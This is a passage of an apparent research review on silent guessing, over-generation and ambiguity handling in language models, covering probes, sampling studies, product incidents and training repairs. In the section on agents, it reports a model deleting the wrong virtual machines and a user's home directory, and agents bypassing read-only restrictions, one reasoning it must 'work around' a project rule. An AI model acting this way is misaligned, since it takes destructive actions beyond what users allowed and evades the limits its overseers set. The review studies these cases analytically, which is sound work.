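Telling a model to watch for ambiguity can make it treat clear sentences as ambiguous. *CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg et al., 2025) tested this with pronouns, using 962 clear sentences and 968 ambiguous ones and varying the wording of the prompt. In "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question", "he" is almost certainly Matthew. In "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon", "she" could be either woman.

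| Who answered, and how | Clear sentences resolved correctly | Ambiguous sentences detected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain question | 87.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o, told to answer "Ambiguous" where that applies | 41.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o, asked whether "the ambiguity here" can be resolved | 5.2% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, plain question | 90.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told to answer "Ambiguous" where that applies | 86.2% | 5.5% |
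| Llama 3.1 70B, told to check for ambiguity step by step | 42.9% | 75.2% |
| People | 76.8% | 78.5% |

The prompts mostly changed how readily a model called a sentence ambiguous, and did much less to help it tell ambiguous sentences from unambiguous ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 showed the same trade-off, with 41.6% and 73.2% when instructed to answer "Ambiguous".

The scoring method made the human results look much better than they are. People chose from options such as "probably Chloe". On a clear sentence, "probably" with the right name counted as correct, and on an ambiguous sentence any "probably" counted as detecting the ambiguity. Someone who always answered "probably" with the likelier name could have scored well on both. If only definite answers count on the clear sentences, the human score there falls from 76.8% to 50.9%. The models had to choose between a name and "Ambiguous"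 in the prompts that raised the possibility of ambiguity. A fairer test would let them hedge too, as users would want them to when they state an assumption.

The same weights gave very different results with different prompts, so the prompt strongly affects whether a model reports ambiguity. But the instruction that greatly changed GPT-4o's answers hardly affected Llama's, so training must determine how a model responds to the prompt. Shore and colleagues suspect that the cause is the incentive to guess described by Kalai and colleagues, but they did not compare training methods.

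### Probes for ambiguity

A model may have information about ambiguity that its answers don't show, so researchers also examine its activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a prompt. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the prompt from these numbers, such as whether it is ambiguous. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

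Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, trained probes on three assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes told ambiguous questions from clear ones with 91% to 97% accuracy, compared with 51% to 62% for Su and Cardie's models when they answered in words. Probes that used only one neuron (a single position in the list of numbers a probe reads) in Mistral and Gemma, or three in Llama, were nearly as accurate.

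The probes may have measured question length rather than ambiguity, which would weaken this apparently strong evidence of hidden knowledge. The clear questions were the ambiguous ones with details added. For example, "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" became "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?" Clear questions were therefore usually longer, and a probe could have done well by measuring length alone.

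The researchers' method would make question length easy to detect, because they averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a question. Many language models have a few neurons with very large values on the first token of any text and small values elsewhere. If such a neuron has a value of 1,000 on the first token and 0 on the others, its average is 100 for a question of ten tokens and 67 for one of fifteen. This would explain why so few neurons were enough, why the same ones worked on two datasets, and why the probes were already accurate within the first five layers. The probes also correctly classified about nine in ten trivia questions as clear, but trivia questions tend to be long and detailed, so this result doesn't rule out length as the explanation.

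Zhang and colleagues then changed the activations, which better tests whether the model uses them. They took ambiguous questions that the models had answered directly and pushed the activations towards those seen when the models had declined or asked for clarification. Changing three neurons made Llama decline or ask on 52% of the AmbigQA questions. Changing one neuron had this effect on 18% of questions in Mistral and 13% in Gemma, and changing all the neurons had it on between 54% and 69% in the three models.

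The finished weights can therefore produce the cautious reply without retraining. But the researchers changed the activations only on ambiguous questions. The same change might also make a model decline clear questions, which would suggest that it increases caution in general rather than acting on ambiguity specifically. All the models were post-trained, so the experiment can't show which stage of training produced the effect.

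Wang and colleagues did examine base models. They trained probes to tell whether a financial question was unclear about which part of a company it meant or about which measure, such as which of two definitions of profit. Probes on two post-trained Qwen models were right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for always naming the more common type. On the base versions, they were right 71% and 74% of the time. Fine-tuning a smaller Qwen model on examples of well-aimed clarifying questions made it much better at asking them, but probes identified the type of ambiguity no better than before.

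This pattern suggests that the silence comes from post-training. The model would acquire the information in pretraining, and later training would determine whether it acts on it. The evidence is thin, though, because a probe might identify the type from words such as "income" even if the model does not represent the ambiguity itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and list the controls that the result still needs, including a comparison with a classifier given only the words.

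Missing details may be less detectable in a model's activations than competing meanings. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) used invented words, some with two separate meanings and some with one broad meaning that covered two narrower ones. A clue to the intended meaning changed the activations for words with two separate meanings, especially in the middle layers, but hardly changed them for words with one broad meaning. If requests work like words, a model's activations may reflect that "bank" has two meanings without similarly reflecting that "write an email" is vague.

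### Several readings in the sampled replies

Sampling many continuations of one prompt is another way to see whether a model keeps several readings open. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) did this with sentence openings that could be parsed in more than one way. In an invented example, "The coach knew the player" could be a complete sentence or continue with "was tired". The share of continuations that fitted each reading showed how strongly the model expected it. The models often kept more than one reading open, and further clues usually moved them towards the right one.

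These models predate today's chat assistants, so training on ordinary text prediction seems to be enough for a model to represent several readings. This counts against the idea that pretraining leaves models unable to detect ambiguity. It also fits the results of Mo and colleagues, whose base models often split their translations between two meanings until instruction tuning concentrated them on one.

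Some of the variety remains after post-training. In *Generation space size*, Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) sampled ten replies to each prompt and measured how much their meanings varied. In all five small assistants tested, replies to ambiguous prompts varied more on average than replies to clear ones. The difference was statistically reliable but small. If the 1,740 prompts were split about evenly between ambiguous and clear, a random ambiguous prompt would have produced more varied replies than a random clear one only 54% to 59% of the time, depending on the model.

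The spread was also greater for prompts on which a model sometimes asked a clarifying question. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a way to predict when a model will ask. That interpretation is partly circular, because mixing questions with answers in itself makes a model's replies more varied.

### Predicting length before the first word

Over-generation raises the similar question of whether a model might already be heading for a long reply before it writes anything. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected the activations of four assistants and their base models at the end of each prompt. They had the models generate replies by always choosing the most likely token, and trained probes to predict each reply's length in tokens from these activations.

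The probes' predictions correlated strongly with the actual lengths in the assistants and less strongly in the base models. Probes trained on one collection of prompts also worked on another, though less accurately. As with ambiguity, the models could not report what a probe could detect. When the researchers asked them to estimate the length of their own replies, the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and most of the assistants did only slightly better.

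Dong and colleagues call this planning, but the probe may only be detecting the type of request. A person could guess from the prompt that a request for an essay will get a longer reply than a request for a date. They also leave open whether the activations influence the reply at all. A better test would compare prompts of the same type, or check whether changing the activations changes the length of the reply.

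The correlation may be stronger in assistants because post-training taught them how long each type of answer should be, as the LongWriter experiments would suggest. It could also be weaker in base models because they stop less predictably and needed example exchanges in their prompts. The decoding rule was the same throughout, so it can't explain why length differed between prompts. With random sampling, one prompt can produce replies of many lengths, and a single prediction would capture only their average.

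### Finding the token that commits an answer

A probe can suggest where an answer is heading, but not when the alternatives disappear. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for that moment by restarting an answer from every token. They had GPT-3.5 write one answer. Then, at each position, they sampled 30 continuations from every next token with a probability of at least 5% and recorded the final answers. A sudden change in the mix of final answers from one position to the next marks a point where the final answer became fixed.

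In one question, the model had to name an American actress born on a certain date. At the start, the most common outcome was the correct answer, Robin Tunney. After the model wrote "Mia" as the 34th token, nearly every continuation ended with the wrong actress, Mia Sara. Forks also occurred at tokens that look unimportant. In a word problem about electricity use, the most likely final answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket.

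The method uses about a million tokens per answer, so the researchers examined only 30 questions for each of seven tasks. They found at least one sudden change in 63% of answers to a letter puzzle, 43% of answers on a general knowledge test and 27% on school mathematics, but in only 7% of short stories and none of the answers to a coin-flipping puzzle. In most answers without a sudden change, the model favoured one outcome throughout.

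Those figures describe only the path the model took. The researchers also calculated the chance that a fresh attempt would complete the answer without drawing a token that greatly changed the mix of outcomes. The average chance was between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. An answer can therefore look settled throughout even though a different draw would have led to a different outcome.

Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually plan what they will say, while a language model's output may be determined only as it is generated. This is compatible with the evidence of planning from probes. A prompt can make one outcome much more likely than the others, which is enough for a probe to predict it, even though a single token can still lead to a different outcome.

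The result suggests that weights, decoding and context interact. The weights determine which tokens are likely at the fork, decoding picks one, and the model continues from that token. The experiment used one old post-trained model, so it can't show whether post-training moves the forks earlier or makes them more one-sided.

None of the seven tasks was designed around ambiguous requests, where a model may commit to one interpretation very early. If a model answers "Who played Annie?" with a bare name, it has committed to one film within the first word or two. A reply that starts with "In the 1982 film" commits just as early, but it shows the user which film the answer is about.

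## Evidence from products in use

How much silent guessing matters in practice depends partly on how often people send requests as incomplete as "Who played Annie?" *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) estimated this from 600 English requests in OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A language model sorted the requests by how much was missing and classed more than 23% as critically underspecified, meaning that a good answer would be difficult without the missing detail. One person asked for places to park near 72nd Street, and another asked why a friend barely talked to them anymore.

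GPT-4, with its default system prompt, usually answered such requests directly. It asked clarifying questions or hedged more often as requests left out more information, but direct answers remained much more common. In simulated requests for film recommendations, direct answers to the vaguest requests were longer than any other kind of reply, because GPT-4 added explanations and extended its lists. Silent guessing and over-generation therefore occurred together in these replies. The 23% figure is rough because the researchers checked their classifier only on artificial requests.

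*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examines how assistants replied to real users. It labels conversations from WildChat and Bing Chat, which both ran on OpenAI models, and from MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant.

| | Chatbot as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's turns that asked for clarification | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant's turns that gave more than the user reasonably asked for | 45% | 5% |
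| User's turns that reworded a request or corrected the assistant | 23% | 7% |

(The last row adds the paper's separate rates for rewording and correcting.)

The difference in over-generation is very large, even allowing for the labelling by GPT-4o-mini, which had to judge what counts as reasonable. The result for clarification is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Shaikh and colleagues report that models clarify a third as often as people, but the people in that comparison are the chatbots' users, who have a different role. People playing the assistant asked for clarification as rarely as the chatbots did. They may have needed to ask less, since their users seldom had to correct them. The tasks also differed between the collections, so the comparison is loose.

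### Why logs seldom reveal a cause

Some patterns in logs that look causal may not be. Users in WildChat reworded or corrected something in 12% of turns, but in 30% of the turns that followed an earlier correction. Shaikh and colleagues interpret this as early failures leading to later ones, which would fit the experiments with planted errors. But the same rates would arise without any failure causing another if 40% of conversations had a 30% chance of a correction at every turn and the other 60% had no corrections.

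In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to label causes directly. From 20,574 sessions with coding agents, they extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misread the developer's intention in 27% of them and gone beyond the request in 10%. In one case, an agent took "pagination" to mean infinite scrolling when the developer wanted to move from page to page.

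The developer had left out something important in 44% of the misread requests, but that doesn't explain why the agent guessed instead of asking. In 27% of all episodes, the labelling model couldn't determine a cause from the log, and its cause labels matched human experts' labels only 72% of the time. The study also misses wrong guesses that nobody noticed and mistakes that developers fixed without mentioning them.

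Tracing a guess to the weights would require comparing different models on similar requests, which Tang and colleagues couldn't do. One of their two sources didn't record which model the agent used, and in the other, *SWE-chat* (2026), Claude models wrote about 95% of the labelled replies. In one *SWE-chat* session, a user asked for an edit to a README file and the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. The agent clearly did the wrong thing, but its training, its standing instructions or something earlier in the session could each explain why.

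*Wink* (2026) reviewed sessions that users of one coding tool had marked "Dislike" and found problems including unrequested changes and infinite loops. A review of disliked sessions can't show how often satisfied users also got unrequested changes.

The Decoder reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pauses to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. Training may explain this, but the agent also has a dedicated tool for asking the user questions, and usage figures can't separate the effects of the two.

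### Faults in serving and in the system prompt

Companies have records that outside researchers lack, including which weights, prompt and serving software produced a reply. In August and September 2025, Claude users complained of worse answers, and Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs in its serving systems. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), a routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. A server misconfiguration corrupted some output as the model generated it, and a compiler bug disrupted the step that picks the most likely tokens.

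The bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made them hard to tell apart. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate them. Anthropic deployed fixes and by 12 September saw no continuing problems. So serving faults can make answers worse without any change to the weights. But these accounts describe poor quality in general, not longer replies or more guessing, so they are only indirect evidence here.

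Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a second wave of complaints, in spring 2026, to three changes in the software around the model. The company's API, which gives developers direct access to the models, was unaffected.

| Change | What went wrong | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Users found the agent less intelligent | 4 March | 7 April |
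| Old reasoning cleared from the context | Forgetfulness and repetition | 26 March | 10 April |
| Instruction to be brief | Lower coding quality | 16 April | 20 April |

A bug in Claude Code caused something close to drift by deleting the model's earlier reasoning, which Claude Code normally keeps in context. To reduce costs, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. The bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier edits. Engineers took over a week to find the cause, partly because the bug appeared only in resumed sessions and an unrelated change hid it in most of their tests.

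This complicates one explanation for the running-sum results, that reasoning models may have handled earlier errors because the software removed their old reasoning. The model needs only the previous total for that task, but in a long coding session it may need the reasoning that led it to reject an approach an hour earlier.

Claude Opus 4.7 was wordier than the model before it, which Anthropic says also made it better at hard problems. The company used training, prompting and changes to the interface to reduce this over-generation. It added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more.

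Several weeks of internal testing found no harm. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of tests to see what each line did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. The 3% is a rough measure of the damage because it comes from one test and Anthropic says the line did harm in combination with other prompt changes. Anthropic reports that all three problems are resolved but doesn't give measurements from before and after each fix.

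The extra words apparently came with the new model. A prompt could suppress them, but the work got somewhat worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* found a similar trade-off in training, where a length penalty reduced factual accuracy. A product team that measured only the length of replies would have counted both the prompt and the penalty as successes.

### A verbal habit that began with a reward

In OpenAI's best-documented case, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and later models used the word even more. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces this to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The habit isn't one of the three failures, but it does add a little unrequested content, and the investigation went further than most in separating the effects of the prompt from those of the weights.

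Replies from ChatGPT's Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per reply as elsewhere. This first clue pointed to the personality's system prompt, which asked for playful language and could have explained the whole pattern.

OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. The company also tracked mentions of the creatures during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, although the reward applied only with the prompt, so the habit had spread beyond the prompt where the model learned it.

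The habit probably also spread through SFT, because developers reuse model outputs as training examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. A reward can therefore make a habit more common in one model, and training on that model's outputs can pass the habit to the next. Long answers and immediate guesses could spread the same way if reward models favour them, though OpenAI didn't test that.

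OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company added an instruction against goblins to its coding product, Codex. It hasn't reported how a model trained entirely after the fix behaves. The audit is strong evidence about the source, but retraining the same model without the reward would provide stronger evidence.

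### Agents that do more than users asked

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, now treat overreach by agents as a separate problem. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, quotes the card as attributing this to eagerness to finish the task and a readiness to assume that anything not clearly prohibited was allowed. In one internal test, a user told GPT-5.6 Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The model didn't find them where it looked, so it deleted 5, 6 and 7.

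This combines over-generation with a silent guess, and the guess's effects were irreversible for whoever needed those machines. The card's diagnosis describes the model's behavior but doesn't identify the data or reward that caused it.

After release, GPT-5.6 also deleted some users' files when running with full access and no sandbox (a barrier that limits what a program can reach). The Decoder reports that the model tried to overwrite a variable for a temporary directory and wiped the user's home directory instead. OpenAI says this shouldn't happen even in unprotected mode, but the system card had already recorded the model taking destructive actions without asking. The company responded by steering users towards safer permission settings and adding safeguards, which limit the damage but don't make the model less likely to attempt destructive actions.

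In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, a later model than Sol, drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. This suggests that the weights matter, but the flags cover misaligned behaviour in general, so overreach alone may have fallen by a different amount.

Lim and Neo compare prompt and weights more directly. In another of their tests on continued coding sessions, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. Depending on the model, agents got around the restriction in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. An agent could reasonably think that the restriction was a setup mistake the user wanted fixed, so this was not clearly overreach. The researchers therefore reran the same 100 sessions with a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions.

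Adding the rule stopped the behaviour entirely in GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Kimi K3 still triggered the check in 13 sessions. In one, its reasoning described the rule as a hard constraint and concluded that it needed to "work around it". These cases must be partly due to Kimi K3's weights, because the other models had the same rule and the same starting sessions.

The automatic judge flagged Kimi K3 for treating questions as instructions in 31 of 100 sessions, but this finding is less certain. A human reviewer who checked a small sample rejected some of the judge's verdicts because the edits touched only comments or documentation. Whether a user would mind such edits probably depends on the project.

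### What quick reversals can test

Product failures can start in training or at inference, but causes at inference are easier to test. An engineer can delete a line from a system prompt, put it back, and run the same tasks each time with the same weights. Engineers can test serving software the same way. Anthropic withdrew its instruction to be brief after four days. OpenAI could not remove a reward from a model that had already learned from it, and a new training run would have taken far longer and probably changed other things as well.

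Anthropic introduced the instruction on the same day as Opus 4.7, so timing alone could not show which one was responsible for worse code that week. Removing lines from the prompt separated the two possible causes, especially since the drop also appeared in the older Opus 4.6. A company could get still better evidence by giving the instruction to a random half of sessions and comparing reply length, the number of clarifying questions and how often users corrected the agent.

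A habit that fades when a prompt is removed did not necessarily begin with that prompt. Mentions of goblins by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, which on its own would have suggested that the prompt was the cause. But GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

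## Trials of repairs in training and at inference

Product teams usually fix whatever they can change fastest, so their fixes seldom show which kind of repair works best. Researchers have compared repairs more carefully, mostly for one failure, in which a model gets a request in pieces, answers too early and never recovers.

### Training a model on its own one-message answers

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) argue in *FOUND IN CONVERSATION* that a model that gets lost when a problem arrives over several turns still has the ability to solve it. They therefore train the model's behaviour in conversation on the answers it gives when the whole problem comes in one message. They tried this on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using Laban and Hayashi's turn-by-turn test.

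The first stage is SFT on school mathematics problems split into pieces. In the example conversations, the assistant doesn't answer until the user has supplied every piece. In early turns it says only that it needs more information, because the conversation doesn't yet show what is missing. In later turns it may ask for a particular detail. GPT-4o-mini wrote these replies in varied wording so that the model being trained wouldn't memorise a phrase. Nearly every example ends with a correct answer that the model being trained had written when given the whole problem in one message.

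The second stage is self-distillation. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher, which is usually larger. Here the teacher is the original model, reading all the pieces in one message. The student is the fine-tuned version of the same model, reading the pieces turn by turn along with its own earlier replies. The teacher writes a solution, both assign probabilities to every token of it, and training adjusts the student to reduce

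loss = average over the solution's tokens of [½ KL(teacher ‖ m) + ½ KL(student ‖ m)]

where m is the midpoint between the two sets of probabilities. In the snowball problem, suppose the teacher gives "five" a probability of 90% and "three" 10%, while the student, misled by its earlier guess, gives each 50%. The loss on that token is about 0.10, and it falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's.

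The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The last column shows how much of the original gap between single-message and multi-turn scores the training closed.

| Model | One message, before | Turn by turn, before | Turn by turn, after | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 76% |
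| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 82% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 75% |

These gains are far too large to be due to chance, even with only 103 test problems. The smallest model's gain came with a drop in its one-message score from 60.2 to 52.6. The others lost at most 4.4 points.

Most of the improvement in Llama 3.1 8B came from the second stage, self-distillation. SFT alone raised its score from 44.7 to 55.6. Self-distillation then raised it to 60.0 when the conversation history contained ready-made replies, and to 71.7 when it contained the student model's own, as the theory of exposure bias predicts.

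Results in Chen and colleagues' appendix suggest that premature answers, which they mainly blame for the original failure, are only part of the cause. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B did not attempt an answer in 22.2% of conversations, even after it had received every piece. Training cut this to 3.3%. If the trained model solved 72% of the additional conversations it attempted, these would account for about 14 of the 27 points it gained. A good part of the improvement may therefore have come from teaching the model to answer at the end.

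The training also reduced over-generation. Conversations with the four larger models used 17% to 33% fewer tokens in about as many turns as before, because brief requests for details replaced long attempts based on invented numbers.

With a little extra SFT on final answers, the improvement carried over to other tasks. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 31.4 to 62.0 on database queries and from 45.0 to 84.9 on tool calls. Some of this gain was unrelated to conversation. After training, Phi-4 scored higher on tool calls turn by turn (89.0) than it originally had with everything in one message (67.3), because it had learned the test's strict format from the extra examples.

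### Prompts and gates

The same study tried four repairs that don't change the model's weights. One adds a rule to the system prompt telling the model not to assume any values, to say what is missing, and to answer as soon as it can. Another makes the model start every reply by declaring whether it is ready to answer. The other two let the model attempt an answer only if a separate check finds that the user has supplied enough information. GPT-4o-mini runs the check in one version, and the model itself runs it in the other.

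| Repair | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | OLMo 13B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 44.7 | 58.9 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
| Rule in the prompt | 29.4 | 31.3 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 67.9 |
| Declaring readiness | 27.2 | 39.9 | 51.6 | 56.1 | 68.2 |
| Gate, GPT-4o-mini | 28.5 | 36.8 | 45.6 | 37.9 | 42.5 |
| Gate, same model | 30.7 | 4.4 | 37.7 | 30.0 | 63.0 |
| Both training stages | 60.4 | 71.7 | 78.7 | 77.1 | 82.4 |

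In 15 of the 20 combinations, the repair made the model worse. The gates did the most damage, perhaps because a wrong "no" after the last piece leaves no further chance to answer. Llama 8B's 4.4% presumably means its gate hardly ever opened.

Chen and colleagues conclude that inference-time methods are not enough here, but the two prompts helped the two largest models by as much as 7 points. Frontier models may follow a rule such as "wait until you have everything" better than a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024 does.

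Prompting can also make a model ask more questions without making it ask them at the right moments. Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5, in the emotional support conversations, to clarify when necessary, ask follow-up questions and show empathy. Follow-up questions rose from 10.76% of replies to 42.32%, well above the human supporters' 27.87%. Agreement with the humans about when to ask them rose from 12.5 to 26.4 on the kappa scale, where two human counsellors reached 36.4. Shaikh and colleagues call such gains minimal, which understates this one but is fair for clarifying questions. The model went from never asking those to asking them in 1.16% of replies, and its timing was slightly worse than chance.

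### Restating and rewriting the request

Two trials on the turn-by-turn test gave the model the earlier details again. In one, every user message repeats all the previous details. In the other, the conversation runs as usual and then a final message repeats everything. The scores are averages over Python, database, tool-call and mathematics tasks.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
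| Turn by turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Every message repeats the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| A final message repeats all the pieces | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All the pieces in one message, no conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |

The final recap works better, but a real system can't use it as tested because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. It is mainly useful as a comparison with the bottom row. In both cases the model reads every detail in a single message, but after a recap its context also contains the whole earlier conversation, including its own attempts. That history seems to lower GPT-4o's score by about 14 points and GPT-4o-mini's by about 18.

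If the earlier attempts do the harm, a system could leave them out. Liu and colleagues put a second model, called a mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the conversation and writes one complete request in the user's voice, which the assistant answers. To guide the mediator, another model compares failed conversations with the complete instructions behind them and writes a short list of rules. The researchers used five instructions from each task to produce these rules and excluded those instructions from the test. The scores are averages over the same four kinds of task.

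| Model | Complete request | Turn by turn | Turn by turn, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper prints 92.7 for GPT-5.2 on complete requests, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

Rewriting closed around 60% of the gap without changing the assistant's weights. The gain was largest on tool calls, at 40 points or more for each model. Other ways of condensing the conversation helped much less. With GPT-4o-mini, a plain summary scored 54.7, and Mem0, a system that stores and retrieves facts about the user, scored 56.5.

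The success of this method counts against Liu and colleagues' theory that the missing information must come from the user's history. Their example rules would suit any user. One has the mediator collect the numbers the user gave and ignore the assistant's replies. The mediator has no information about the current request beyond the conversation, so the missing points must mostly have been recoverable from it.

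The rules may also fit this test better than they would fit real users, since the examples came from the same simulated user used in the test. Rewriting can't help on the first turn, before the user has given most of the details, so the assistant may still guess then, although the guess no longer misleads it later.

### Rewarding questions

Other repairs train a model to ask clarifying questions. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on simulated bookings of trains, hotels and restaurants. The model earned reward for putting its reasoning and question in the right format and for the quality of the question, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, but not for completing the booking.

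| Model and method | Bookings completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompting only | 25.6% | 8.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 28.8% | 7.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 45.7% | 5.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 46.2% | 5.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.1% | 6.28 |

Asking made the conversations shorter, because an early question saved several turns of correction. Reinforcement learning's small lead over DPO is well within the error margins. Both methods, unlike SFT, use a signal that some replies are better than others. Each DPO pair contrasted a conversation in which the assistant asked and succeeded with one that had the same goal but in which it didn't ask and failed. In UltraFeedback, replies that asked questions tended to lose. The same algorithm can therefore encourage or discourage questions, depending on which replies are preferred.

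The reward doesn't penalise needless questions, a weakness that Acikgoz and colleagues partly acknowledge. A reply without a question can't earn full marks for format. The falling number of turns suggests that the model didn't ask too many questions in this test, but the test bookings came from the same collection as the training data, and many of them needed clarification.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* penalizes a model for each question it asks. A shopper refers to an item in a scene, as in "What size is that jacket?", and the model can ask about one attribute at a time or name an item. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question loses 0.1. If the shopper could mean either of two jackets, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking a question that identifies the right one leads to a score of 0.9. A question improves the expected score if it raises the chance of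 a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points.

Without training, Qwen2.5-7B asked something in 51.9% of the cases that needed no question and asked nothing in 73.9% of the cases that needed one. Most of its questions were offers of further help, such as adding an item to the basket. It therefore both over-generated and guessed silently, as GPT-4 did in its film recommendations. It averaged 0.486 points, less than a policy of never asking (0.584).

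The paper's own method, BACE, leaves the writing to a frozen model that has already learned from perfect examples through SFT. That model drafts both a question and an answer, and a small trained chooser picks one. Training the decision separately is meant to keep the wording from getting worse. The chooser added almost nothing to the SFT model, averaging 0.940 points against 0.938. It did avoid the damage that ordinary reinforcement learning caused. In one of five GRPO runs, the model largely stopped asking second questions and the average fell to 0.881. The chooser's results with a weaker SFT model are better evidence for the method, since it raised the score from 0.908 to 0.945.

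More than 99% of the chooser's decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one item is still possible. A programmer could write that rule in one line, given the list of possible items. The test supplies that list, which contains a single item whenever the reference is clear. A chat assistant asked "Who played Annie?" gets no list of possible meanings and has to come up with the films itself.

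### Listing every reading

A model can avoid both the guess and the extra turn by answering each reading separately. Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B to do this. For the request about horror films and thrillers, it should write a query and a one-line explanation for each reading of the budget.

The reward depends on whether the request is ambiguous. If it is, the score is the share of valid answers that the model lists, so answering for only one of two valid readings earns 0.5. If the request is clear, the score is the share of listed answers that are right, so a correct answer alongside two wrong ones earns 0.33. Training requires several correct answers to each ambiguous request, but no written explanations or clarifying questions.

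The table compares this training with prompting and SFT. "All readings" is the percentage of ambiguous requests for which the model found every valid answer, and "precision" is the percentage of answers listed for clear requests that were right.

| Method | Databases: all readings | Databases: precision | Conversation: all readings | Conversation: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, 4B | 3.8 | 18.8 | 45.5 | 40.6 |
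| Prompting, 235B | 18.3 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 42.1 |
| SFT, 4B | 58.8 | 74.7 | 20.3 | 70.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, 4B | 74.1 | 74.7 | 61.0 | 40.7 |

On database requests, the small trained model easily beat a prompted model nearly sixty times its size. Its lead was smaller on an unfamiliar collection of databases, where the small model covered all readings 49.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the large prompted model and 9.1% for the SFT model.

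In conversation, six in ten of the answers that the trained model listed for clear questions were wrong or unnecessary, so the training replaced silent guesses with over-generation. Saparina and Lapata reasonably defend this trade where a wrong guess is dangerous, since a user can ignore a spurious reading but can't choose one that the model never mentioned. For everyday questions, the extra answers would soon be tiresome. The reward partly explains the problem, because it doesn't penalize extra readings on ambiguous questions.

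The researchers also found that neither repeated sampling nor differently worded prompts recovered all the readings. They conclude that a model's output distribution doesn't inherently capture ambiguity, which is too strong. Their method samples 16 attempts at each request and reinforces the better ones, so the untrained model must already have found more readings in some attempts than in others, and training made those rare, more complete attempts common.

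### Learning to ask and learning to answer afterwards

A clarifying question helps only if the model then gives the right answer. *Clarification Is Not Enough* scores asking and answering separately on questions about company accounts, with GPT-4o playing the user. After SFT, Llama 3 8B asked for clarification on 68% of the ambiguous questions and Qwen2.5-7B on 71%, up from almost none, and both handled clear questions almost as well as before.

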